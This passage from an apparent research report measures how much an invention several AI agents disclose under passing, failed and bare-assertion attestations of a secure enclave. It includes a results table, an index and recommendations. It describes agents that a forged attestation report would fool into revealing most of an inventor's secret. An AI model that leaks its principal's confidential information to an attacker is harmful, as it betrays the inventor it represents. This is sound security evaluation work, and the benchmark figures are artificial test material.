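| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
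| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| All models | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

A passing attestation seems to have little effect on average, mostly because of two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without them, the average rises from 0.39 to 0.54 when the attestation passes. Both disclosed nothing in at least half of their runs with a passing attestation. They may have treated the attestation as unreliable, or they may have had trouble with the extra step of calling a verification tool before replying, which the prompt required.

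Bottazzi and Park compare the models with an index,

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{d_3-d_2}{|d_2-d_1|+|d_3-d_2|},$$

where $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are a model's scores in the first three columns. A model that responds only to the attestation scores 1, and one that responds only to the bare assertion scores 0. A negative score means that a passing attestation reduced disclosure. Grok 3 scores 0.97, GPT-5.2 scores 0.09 and GPT-4o scores −0.81. The index ignores the size of the response, so Grok 3 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.88) even though the attestation raised Sonnet's disclosure about four times as much.

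Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of whether a model believes it is in an enclave. Every prompt included a summary of *NDAI Agreements*, with a warning that real enclaves aren't perfectly secure and fully protect inventions only up to some limit. A model that held back part of an invention may have believed the attestation and followed the warning. The inventor's agent wrote only one reply, so the experiment can't show whether a cautious agent would have disclosed more later. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the ten models tested, also scored the replies. A study in a real enclave would be difficult, because the enclave is supposed to hide the replies from the researchers.

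Although the attestation was simulated, the results in the passing column are a fair guide to what an agent would reveal to someone who forged a report. In that condition, the tool returned a valid Intel TDX quote, a matching measurement and the status UpToDate. A verifier would return the same result for a report forged with a key stolen through TEE.fail, and an agent that sees only this summary can't distinguish the two. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have revealed most of the invention to the forger.

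All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation, but that caution doesn't protect them against a competent forger, whose report will pass. GPT-5.2 wasn't very cautious even after a failure, when it disclosed more than Claude Opus 4.6 did after a pass.

The prompts didn't tell the agent who owned the server. A useful follow-up would keep the passing attestation and vary the server's owner, to see whether models disclose less when the investor owns it. Until somebody shows that they reliably do, the inventor should answer the five questions before the talks. Ordinary software can check the report and compare the processor with an approved list before releasing any secret to the agent. The inventor can also leave the most valuable details out of the agent's instructions so that it can't disclose them.
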